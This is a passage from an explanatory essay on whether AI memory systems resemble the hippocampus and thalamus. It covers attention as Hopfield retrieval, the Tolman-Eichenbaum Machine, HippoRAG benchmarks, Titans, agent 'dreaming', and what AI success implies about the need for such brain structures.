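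Both kinds of result occur in real transformers. A transformer has many attention units, called heads. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layers mostly average over all items, while heads in later layers average over smaller groups. Much of the time, therefore, attention blends several items instead of recalling a single one.

Ramsauer and colleagues also proved that the number of random patterns their network can store grows exponentially with the length of the patterns. A classic Hopfield network can store only about 14 patterns for every 100 neurons. For one set of values they used, the formula guarantees storage of 7 patterns of 20 numbers each, but tens of billions of patterns of 100 numbers each.

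This comparison overstates attention's advantage, though. A classic Hopfield network stores all its patterns in one fixed set of connections, whereas attention keeps every item in full and compares the cue with each of them. The exponential figure refers to how many items attention can tell apart, and each additional item still takes more space to store.

### What the Tolman-Eichenbaum result proves

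Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, connected attention to a particular model of the hippocampus. In the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, each memory combines a location code, *g*, with a code for what the model sensed there, *x*. The model multiplies every number in *g* by every number in *x*, then stores the resulting list, *p*, by Hebbian learning. If the cue is *q*, one step of recall gives

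(*q*·*p*₁)*p*₁ + (*q*·*p*₂)*p*₂ + …

so each memory comes back in proportion to how well it matches the cue. When the cue is only a location, the sensory part of the result simplifies to

*α*(*g* *G*ᵀ)*X*

where *G* lists the codes of past locations, *X* lists what the model sensed at each, and *α* is a constant. This is attention without the softmax. The locations serve as queries and keys, and the sensations serve as values. If the current location code matches the code for a fountain by 0.9 and the code for a bench by 0.1, the model mostly recalls the fountain.

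The match is exact only for a simplified model. Whittington and colleagues considered a single step of recall, omitted a function that the original model applies to the result, and assumed that training would make certain weighting factors constant.

They then worked in the other direction and gave a transformer the same task as the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. They changed the transformer in three ways:

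- Its queries and keys contained only positions, and its values contained only sensations.
- It could consult only past experience.
- It learned to update its position code from its own movements.

Some parts of the position code came to resemble grid cells. The units that compared the current position with past ones became active in particular locations, like place cells, and these locations changed at random from one environment to the next. The transformer also learned much faster than the original model, but Whittington and colleagues warn that the comparison may not be fair because they had not tuned the original for speed and stopped training it after 20,000 updates, although it can need 50,000.

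Whittington and colleagues say that they have linked transformers to models of the hippocampus, which is a weaker claim than linking them to the brain. The result doesn't cover ordinary language models, because those don't update their position codes from their own movements. It also doesn't show that the hippocampus is the only part of the brain that works like a transformer. People with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so Whittington and colleagues suggest that language areas of the neocortex may work like a transformer too, with their own short-term memory cells.

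*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) nevertheless argues that the hippocampus is the transformer's closest counterpart in the brain, because both bind separate elements together, retrieve context from partial cues and organise sequences. These similarities are real, but if attention describes the neocortex equally well, they can't show that a transformer is more like the hippocampus than the neocortex.

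### HippoRAG: an index made of facts

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model use outside documents. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's context window. It usually turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

This method judges each passage separately, so it can fail when the answer depends on a link between passages. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question asking which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. One passage might mention that Thomas Südhof is at Stanford, and another that he studies Alzheimer's, but neither closely matches the whole question.

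HippoRAG follows the theory that the hippocampus stores an index to the neocortex. The language model plays the neocortex, a graph of facts plays the hippocampal index, and an embedding model plays the areas around the hippocampus. The system works as follows:

1. The language model reads every passage and extracts short facts, such as "Thomas Südhof works at Stanford". Names and phrases become the nodes of a graph, and the facts become links between them.
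2. The embedding model adds links between phrases with nearly the same meaning.
3. When a question arrives, the language model picks out its names, and the system activates the closest nodes, here "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's".
4. An algorithm called personalised PageRank spreads the activation along the links.
5. Each passage receives a score based on how active its phrases are, and the highest-scoring passages go to the language model.

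Personalised PageRank finds the activation *p* that satisfies

*p* = ½*s* + ½*Wp*

where *s* divides the starting activation among the question's nodes, and *W* makes each node share its activation equally among its neighbours. Half the activation returns to the starting nodes at every step, which keeps it from drifting too far away.

Suppose "Stanford" has links to Südhof and one other professor, and "Alzheimer's" has links to Südhof and one other researcher. The two starting nodes each end up with 33 per cent of the activation, Südhof with 17 per cent, and the other two people with 8 per cent each. Südhof gets more than the other two people because activation reaches him from both starting nodes.

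Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG on three sets of 1,000 questions that require information from more than one passage. On 2Wiki, it put 89 per cent of the necessary passages among its first five results, compared with 68 per cent for a strong ordinary retriever. On MuSiQue, the figures were 52 and 49 per cent. On HotpotQA, HippoRAG did slightly worse, with 78 per cent against 79. The researchers say that HotpotQA requires less linking of information, and that 2Wiki's questions suit HippoRAG because they are mostly about named people and things.

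Spreading the activation was important. Scoring passages by the starting nodes alone lowered the average across the three sets from 73 to 56 per cent, and adding only the immediate neighbours gave 59 per cent.

Alternatively, the language model can search several times, using each result to plan the next search. On 2Wiki, this raised ordinary retrieval from 68 to 74 per cent. Using HippoRAG for each search raised the figure to 94, so HippoRAG helped there even when the model searched repeatedly. A single HippoRAG search was 10 to 30 times cheaper than repeated searching, though a language model first has to read the whole collection to build the graph.

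### HippoRAG 2 and a stronger opponent

HippoRAG did less well a year later, when *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with newer embedding models and on a wider range of questions. It performed worse than ordinary retrieval on average. It picked out only the names in a question, so it lost much of the context.

Their successor, HippoRAG 2, makes three changes. It matches the whole question to the stored facts, it asks a language model to discard irrelevant facts, and it adds the passages themselves to the graph, so they can receive and spread activation too. The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones, as F1 scores out of 100. The same language model, Llama 3.3, answered every time, and "ordinary retrieval" is the best embedding model they tested:

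| Questions | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (simple facts) | 54.9 | 61.9 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| PopQA (simple facts) | 32.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 26.1 | 45.7 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| 2Wiki (linked facts) | 42.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 47.3 | 75.3 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval (linked facts) | 6.0 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
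| NarrativeQA (long stories) | 12.9 | 25.7 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| Average over all questions | 38.4 | 57.0 | 53.1 | 59.8 |

HippoRAG 2 made almost no difference on PopQA, HotpotQA and NarrativeQA. Its largest gain was again on 2Wiki. The researchers report a 7-point improvement on linked facts, which matches the gain in finding the right passages, but the answers to those questions improved by about 4 points.

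The researchers also tested which changes mattered. HippoRAG 2 found 87 per cent of the necessary passages on the three main sets of linked questions, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary retrieval. Going back to matching names cut HippoRAG 2's score to 75 per cent, and removing the passages from the graph cut it to 81 per cent. The step that discards irrelevant facts, which the researchers modelled on human recognition memory, added less than one percentage point.

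LightRAG, another system that builds a graph from text, averaged only 6.6 in the table's tests. A different team, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), has since compared it with HippoRAG 2 in *CodaRAG*, using sampled questions about medicine and novels, and the results were much closer. HippoRAG 2 gave more accurate answers in seven of eight comparisons, but LightRAG retrieved more of the relevant evidence in six. The ranking of such systems evidently depends a good deal on the test.

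Li and colleagues were mainly testing their own system, CodaRAG, which is also inspired by complementary learning systems. It searches a graph by following links to close neighbours, running personalised PageRank, and finding nodes with a similar position in the graph. It answered most kinds of question more accurately than HippoRAG 2 but did slightly worse on summaries. The biological connection is loose, because the "slow" part of CodaRAG is another way of searching the graph and doesn't learn gradually from experience.

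### Memories inside a network

The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides AI memory into three families and compares each to a part of the brain. Implicit memory is in the model's weights, like knowledge in the neocortex. Explicit memory is in an outside store, like the hippocampus, and retrieving from it leaves the language model unchanged. Agentic memory tracks goals and past actions, like the prefrontal cortex. Some newer designs don't fit neatly into these families, because they store recent information in weights that change while the model is working.

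The best known is Titans, which Google researchers presented around the start of 2025. It contains a small network, *M*, that keeps learning as the model reads. For each piece of text, the model produces a key and a value, and *M* tries to give the value when it receives the key. Its error determines how its weights change:

*S* ← *ηS* − *θ* × (gradient of the error)

*M* ← (1 − *α*)*M* + *S*

This is similar to the small error-correcting memory described earlier, which also changed more when its answer was further from the true value. Titans adds the running total *S*, which lets a surprise affect how strongly the memory stores what comes just afterwards, and *α*, which makes old contents fade.

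The Google team tested versions of Titans with 170 million to 760 million parameters, trained on up to 30 billion tokens. They reported better language modelling than ordinary transformers and several recurrent designs, and successful retrieval from texts of more than two million tokens. In late 2025 an independent team published *Titans Revisited*, a small-scale reimplementation. Their version did not always beat established methods, partly because of how it splits its input into chunks, but adding the memory network consistently improved results over attention alone. This supports the memory network more than the full design, and the tests were too small to show how well either would work in a leading language model.

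Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, extends the idea to many sets of weights that change at different rates. Its test model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion parameters. McClelland and colleagues suspected that the brain also has learning rates between the fast and slow extremes. However, neither Titans nor Hope copies the hippocampus's code for keeping similar events apart, which is its most distinctive feature in McClelland and colleagues' theory.

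*MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stores new knowledge in the weights of a separate memory model. A language model first turns a set of documents into questions and answers, including some that combine several facts or documents. The memory model trains on these, and the main model, which never changes, later sends it a series of simple questions. Quek and colleagues report strong results on three question-answering tests.

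Presenting the same facts in many forms is a little like replay, and freezing the main model preserves what it has already learned. But the memory model needs a whole training run to absorb new documents, and this slow learning makes it more like a second neocortex than a hippocampus.

*ComMem* (Sun, Cui and colleagues, 2026) follows the theory more closely. It helps CLIP, a model that matches images with text, adapt to unfamiliar kinds of images without being given the correct labels. A fast memory keeps the images that CLIP classified most confidently, and a slow memory makes small adjustments to the text description of each category. The researchers report that the system beat earlier methods across 15 image datasets and that both memories were important to the result.

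Even here, the resemblance is partial, because ComMem averages the stored images in each category before using its fast memory, and in the theory the neocortex does that averaging.

### Does the benefit come from the biology?

Some of these systems owe their design to hippocampal theory, while others have little more than a name in common with it:

| System | What it shares with hippocampal theory | Source of its main method |
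|---|---|---|
| Episodic control | Acting on single remembered events | A theory of what the hippocampus is for |
| HippoRAG | An index that links contents stored elsewhere | Web search |
| ComMem | A fast, detailed memory and a slow, general one | Existing methods for adapting image models |
| Experience replay | Repeated training on stored events | Reinforcement learning |
| Titans | Stronger memory for surprising events | Ordinary network training |
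| Ordinary retrieval | Looking things up in a separate store | Document search |

Jia and colleagues describe ordinary retrieval as an "AI Hippocampus", but the label doesn't change how retrieval works. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, uses terms from cognitive science more cautiously, only as motivation.

There is good evidence that a separate, fast memory helps. DQN did far worse without replay, and episodic control learned faster at the start. Removing the hippocampal part of Khadangi's language model made it forget more. In the HippoRAG 2 tests, ordinary retrieval scored about 19 points higher on average than no retrieval.

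The evidence that copying the biology helps is much weaker. HippoRAG 2 added only about 3 points to those 19, and personalised PageRank, which the original HippoRAG relied on heavily, came from web search. Hippocampal theory gave the researchers a reason to build an index of linked facts, which helped on questions like those in 2Wiki. But they could have reached the same design by noticing that ordinary retrieval treats every passage separately.

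One detail of HippoRAG could have tested more directly whether imitating the brain helps. Search engines usually give rare words more weight, which requires knowing the total number of documents. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues thought that a brain could not easily calculate this, so they used a simpler weight that depends only on how many passages contain a given phrase. Removing the weight lowered the average share of necessary passages found from 73 to 71 per cent. That shows that some weighting helps, but to show that imitating the brain helps, the simpler weight would have to outperform the usual one.

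Rawlinson and Kowadlo's hippocampus-inspired image classifier scored slightly lower than rivals that included a learner based on the fruit fly's sense of smell. Like the classifier, this learner spreads its inputs over a large set of cells and lets only a few become active. Flies don't have a hippocampus, so codes with little overlap seem to be a general solution to interference rather than one specific to the hippocampus.

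Papers can also overstate the evidence from patients. *Panini* (2026) justifies its external memory for language models on the grounds that people with hippocampal damage can still acquire general knowledge but can't form new episodic memories. But H.M. and other adults with such damage learned new facts very poorly, so adults may need the hippocampus to learn facts too. If anything, this is a better argument for an external memory, since language models mostly store facts there.

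Language models have made least use of the part of the theory that describes transfer from fast memory to slow memory. HippoRAG's language model never learns from its graph, however often it retrieves the same facts. DQN and Khadangi's model do train their main networks on stored examples, and Rawlinson and Kowadlo plan to add this to theirs. To transfer memories well, a system would also have to select what to keep, what to correct and what to delete. *Learning to Remember* counts these tasks as part of memory, but a search program does not do them by itself.

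## Do today's AI systems show that intelligence needs no thalamus or hippocampus?

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

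AI agents are language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor. They also often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

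Anthropic does not publish Claude's full design, but the large language models with public designs are mostly stacks of one repeated block, with no standard part modelled on a thalamus or a hippocampus. If a network like that can help prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years, intelligence may not need either structure.

The proof is good evidence for the single-network claim, but the network did not work alone. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof's 17 million lines would not fit in a context window of even several million tokens, so most of it must have been stored in files while Claude worked on parts of it. In effect, the network had a very large external memory. Mathematicians use notebooks too, but unlike the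 network, they also remember from one day to the next what the notes are about.

### "But where's the hippocampus?"

In the October 2025 interview *AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, which part of human intelligence AI had most failed to copy. Karpathy compared the transformer to cortical tissue because it can learn from text, audio or video, much as the cortex can take on a different sense after surgeons reroute the nerves. He likened newer models' written step-by-step reasoning to the prefrontal cortex, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to the basal ganglia. He then asked, "But where's the hippocampus?" and saw no obvious answer. He thought engineers could perhaps skip some parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, but he did not mention the thalamus.

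A language model starts each conversation with an empty context window and the same weights as before. Karpathy said that people build up something like a context window during the day and that the brain distils some of it into its connections during sleep, but that language models have no such stage. He imagined adding one, in which a model would review what had happened, write practice examples for itself and train on them, perhaps storing the result in a small set of extra weights for each user. This is close to what the theory of complementary learning systems says the hippocampus does for the neocortex.

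Patel gave some figures that show how different a model's two stores are. Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes 16 bits, the weights hold

70 billion × 16 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits

for each token of training text. When the finished model reads a token, however, it stores keys and values for attention that take up 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits. That is 35 million times as much. Karpathy therefore described the weights as a hazy recollection of the training text and the context window as working memory. A model answers questions about a book much better if someone pastes in the chapter.

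The ratio compares storage space, not learning. Fewer than 20 bits are enough to identify a token, so most of the 2.6 million bits stored for each one can't be new information about the text. But using an ever-longer context window as a substitute for a hippocampus does take a lot of storage. At 320 kilobytes per token, the keys and values would take up more room than the model's 140 gigabytes of weights after about 430,000 tokens. Newer designs compress this store, and some researchers hope that context windows will eventually hold the six months or so of experience that a new employee needs to become useful.

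### Notes and "dreaming"

A year after that interview, the leading systems do carry information from one session to the next, mostly as text. ChatGPT began saving memories in April 2024, but only during a conversation, and usually only when the user gave a strong hint. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that read past chats and selected what to keep, then replaced it with a more capable version in June 2026. If a user has mentioned a trip to Singapore in July, the new version can later update the memory to record that the trip has happened.

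Anthropic gave its agents a feature with the same name on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The agents already kept notes as they worked. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that a scheduled process now reviews those notes and the records of past sessions. It looks for repeated mistakes and for methods that several agents have settled on, then reorganises the notes. According to the description of a company workshop that month, *Agents that remember*, when a session closes, an agent without such additions loses everything it learned.

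ChatGPT's memory has improved steadily in tests that OpenAI itself wrote. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the success rate for recalling facts about a user rose from 41.5 per cent in 2024 to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. The score for keeping memories up to date rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026. The newest version still failed to recall about one fact in six and to make about one update in four.

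A high score on LoCoMo, a widely used public test of long-term memory, is little evidence of how a memory system would cope with years of use. Its questions cover conversations spread over many sessions, but a current model can fit a whole LoCoMo conversation into its context window. This limitation applies to the score of 91.6 cited in the unsigned explainer *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds* (2026), which the memory-software company Mem0 reported for its own product.

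For agents, it matters more whether memory improves their work. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in tests run by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. The agents had remembered, for example, how to work around problems with particular file types. The improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate, because completion could have risen from 2 to 12 per cent or from 15 to 90. The explainer also mentions a smaller gain on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, where an agent with a memory called ReasoningBank scored 8.3 points higher than one without memory.

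This kind of dreaming resembles replay in the hippocampus, since both go back over recent experience between periods of activity and favour some parts of it. But replay is thought to train the neocortex, while ChatGPT's dreaming and Anthropic's version of it change only the text that the model will look up later and leave its weights unchanged.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel doubts that anyone can build up a new skill through notes. He imagines a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has never played either. *When Memories Get Good*, by contrast, predicts that better notes will provide quite useful continual learning over 2026 and 2027. Models already write themselves summaries when a context window fills up, and developers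 are working to improve those summaries.

They may both be right about different kinds of learning. A sentence can explain how to open an awkward file, but probably not how to play a saxophone. H.M. got better at mirror tracing without remembering that he had practised. An agent with notes has nearly the opposite problem, because it has a record of the practice but its weights haven't changed.

### Getting experience into the weights

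Cursor, a widely used code editor, does learn from its users by updating a model's weights. The model powers Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and keeps training on which suggestions people accept. But it learns the same task from everyone. Ordinary training needs far more examples than one person or company can supply in a day, so it can't yet teach a model how a particular office works.

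Patel discusses a method that might need fewer examples, on-policy self-distillation. It uses the model's own context window as a teacher:

1. The model works through a long session, so its context window fills with what it has learned about the job.
2. A copy of the model without that context tries a similar task.
3. At each token that the copy writes, training moves its probabilities towards those of the experienced version.

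For example, an agent may learn during a session that a company tests its software with an unusual command. Where that command belongs, the experienced version might give it a probability of 90 per cent and the copy only 5 per cent. Training would raise the copy's probability. The copy can learn this way from every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for the whole attempt. Patel also expects this method to disturb the model's other knowledge less than training on a transcript of the session would. Once the copy makes a mistake, though, the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake, and the experienced version's probabilities become less useful for training.

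Of these methods, self-distillation comes closest to the transfer from hippocampus to neocortex, because a fast, temporary store trains a slow, lasting one. Patel also describes a more speculative kind of dreaming, in which a model would build simulations of its work and practise in them. He points to EfficientZero, a game-playing program that simulates dozens of games for every step it takes in a real one. He thinks it would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. Rats also replay paths they have never taken, which may serve a similar purpose.

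A third approach lets a model edit its weights directly. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that in November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and it edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026) adds in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that the model could repair a version of itself that the researchers had broken.

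The model corrected a bad habit without any ordinary training, and the improvement lasted. But it did not store an event or learn new facts from a day's work, which is what Karpathy thought was missing.

New companies are working on the problem too. Engram plans to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-founded Oak Lab, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Neither page backs these founders' hopes with test results. As of late 2026, Salehjahromi and colleagues are still right that using a language model does not normally change its weights.

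### The same jobs under other names

Perhaps the transformer already does much of what a hippocampus and a thalamus do. Attention retrieves stored items from a partial cue, much as the hippocampal region CA3 is thought to. It also works a little like a gate, because an item with an attention weight near zero has almost no effect on the result.

A transformer can also learn quickly within a session. Karpathy described research in which a network reads pairs of numbers that lie on a straight line, such as (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), and must then complete a new pair. Given 4, it should answer 9, without any change to its weights. Researchers found signs that such a network carries out something like gradient descent, the usual training method, as it reads.

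Besides attention, the other main part of each transformer block is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. In Burger, Ahmad and Fusi's podcast discussion *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Nicolò Fusi of Microsoft Research says that these networks hold much of the model's knowledge, such as the fact that a cup falls if someone knocks it off a table. A transformer therefore has a slow store in its weights and a fast one in its context window, although every block has the same design. Complementary learning also requires a way for the fast store to train the slow one, which a transformer lacks.

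The thalamus has a less obvious counterpart in today's AI systems than the hippocampus does. The mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus tracks which cues apply over many trials and adjusts cortical activity accordingly. A transformer can do something similar when an instruction at the start of the context window influences everything that follows. The program around the model also does some routing. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent can divide a job among several others, each with its own instructions and tools. Netflix uses this arrangement to search the logs of hundreds of software builds and send engineers only the patterns worth acting on. But if every device that directs information counted as a thalamus, a telephone exchange would count too, and we would learn nothing about intelligence from the comparison.

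### Seol's giant hippocampus

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, independent researcher Jaeho Seol reverses Karpathy's comparison, arguing that the transformer corresponds to the hippocampus and that AI lacks most of a cortex. He starts from the differences between cortical areas. V1, for example, has a dense layer 4, while an area that responds to motion has thick layers 5 and 6. Engineers once built similar differences into AI. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small patch of an image, and these networks learned to recognise images well from much less training data than the first image transformers needed.

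Transformers have since spread to images and sound. Seol thinks this happened largely because they suit the graphics chips that AI companies already use, and that researchers mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. A mixture of experts doesn't restore a variety of designs, in his view, because the experts are copies of one design with different weights. Since attention links and retrieves things much as the hippocampus does, he concludes that the field has built one giant hippocampus and given it jobs that no hippocampus does, including hearing and the control of behaviour. He would keep the transformer as a memory and connect it to separate networks for sight, sound, working memory and control. The control network would imitate the loops that run through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus.

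Seol's point about data deserves attention, because a system whose design suits its task can learn from much less data. But that doesn't show that a uniform network can't learn the task, and Seol accepts that transformers can do well on images and sound. He also says that scaling reaches its limit when building larger models no longer answers "the architectural question", even if the models are still improving. No test score could count against a limit defined that way. He also proposes a fairer test, which is to build a small system with five different parts and compare it with an ordinary transformer.

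His comparison with the hippocampus also leaves out the feed-forward networks. A transformer with only a question in its context window can still explain photosynthesis or translate a sentence. Most theories assign that kind of general knowledge to the neocortex.

Jia and colleagues offer a third scheme, in which the hippocampus is the outside store that a model searches:

| Part of the brain | Karpathy | Seol | Jia and colleagues |
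|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex in general | The transformer | Mostly missing | The model's weights |
| Prefrontal cortex | Written-out reasoning | Missing | An agent's memory of its goals and actions |
| Hippocampus | Missing | The transformer | Document retrieval |
| Thalamus | Not mentioned | Part of a missing control loop | Not mentioned |

All three schemes describe much the same technology, and each identifies a real similarity. They differ partly because AI systems divide up the work differently from brains. Karpathy calls the context window working memory, but patients like H.M. lost what was in their working memory as soon as they were distracted, while a context window can hold a whole book through any number of interruptions. That makes it more like the hippocampus. But its contents vanish when the session ends, and a hippocampus has to retain memories for longer than one conversation.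 The context window has no exact counterpart in the brain, so the question of which structure it corresponds to may have no correct answer.

Even a complete description of a machine's parts may not reveal what they do. Seol recounts a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a computer chip with about 3,510 transistors. They disabled transistors in a simulation of the chip while it ran *Donkey Kong* and two other games. Disabling some transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*, even though those transistors did general work that was not specific to that game. If disabling parts can mislead researchers about a chip that engineers fully understand, then a loose similarity between attention and the hippocampus is weak evidence that the two do the same thing.

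### What success without the organs proves

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that very different physical materials could support the same mental function, an idea known as multiple realisability. A dialysis machine shows that cleaning blood does not require a kidney, but the blood still has to be cleaned. Similarly, Claude's part in the Riemann proof shows that mathematical research at the highest level does not require a biological hippocampus or thalamus, but a system without these organs can still depend on something that performs their functions.

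Engineers would have to remove a function itself to find out whether it is dispensable. They could take an agent that can finish a day's programming, let it see only the last thousand tokens, and take away its notes and any files it could use as notes. The agent would probably forget what it was building, which would show that the job requires memory for recent events, whichever part of the system provided it.

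People with developmental amnesia can do well on an IQ test but struggle to hold down a job, and a test that fits into one session may similarly overstate an AI system's abilities. Mathematics also has an advantage over most work, because a computer can check a proof. Patel points out that AI companies make most progress where a model can attempt the same task thousands of times in parallel. Nobody can rerun an election campaign that way to find out which speech worked. For such work, a system has to learn from a few experiences, months apart, and success in mathematics is poor evidence that it can do so without something like a hippocampus.

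The transformer's success also doesn't show that the neocortex works like a transformer. Subutai Ahmad of Numenta told Burger and Fusi that all intelligent function happens in the neocortex, but he thinks the two are very different. In his account, which follows the Thousand Brains Theory, about 100,000 cortical columns model the world in parallel and never stop learning. A transformer processes its input one layer after another and predicts the next token from a single final representation, usually without updating its weights. If Ahmad is right about the neocortex, Claude has no equivalent of it, just as it has no thalamus or hippocampus.
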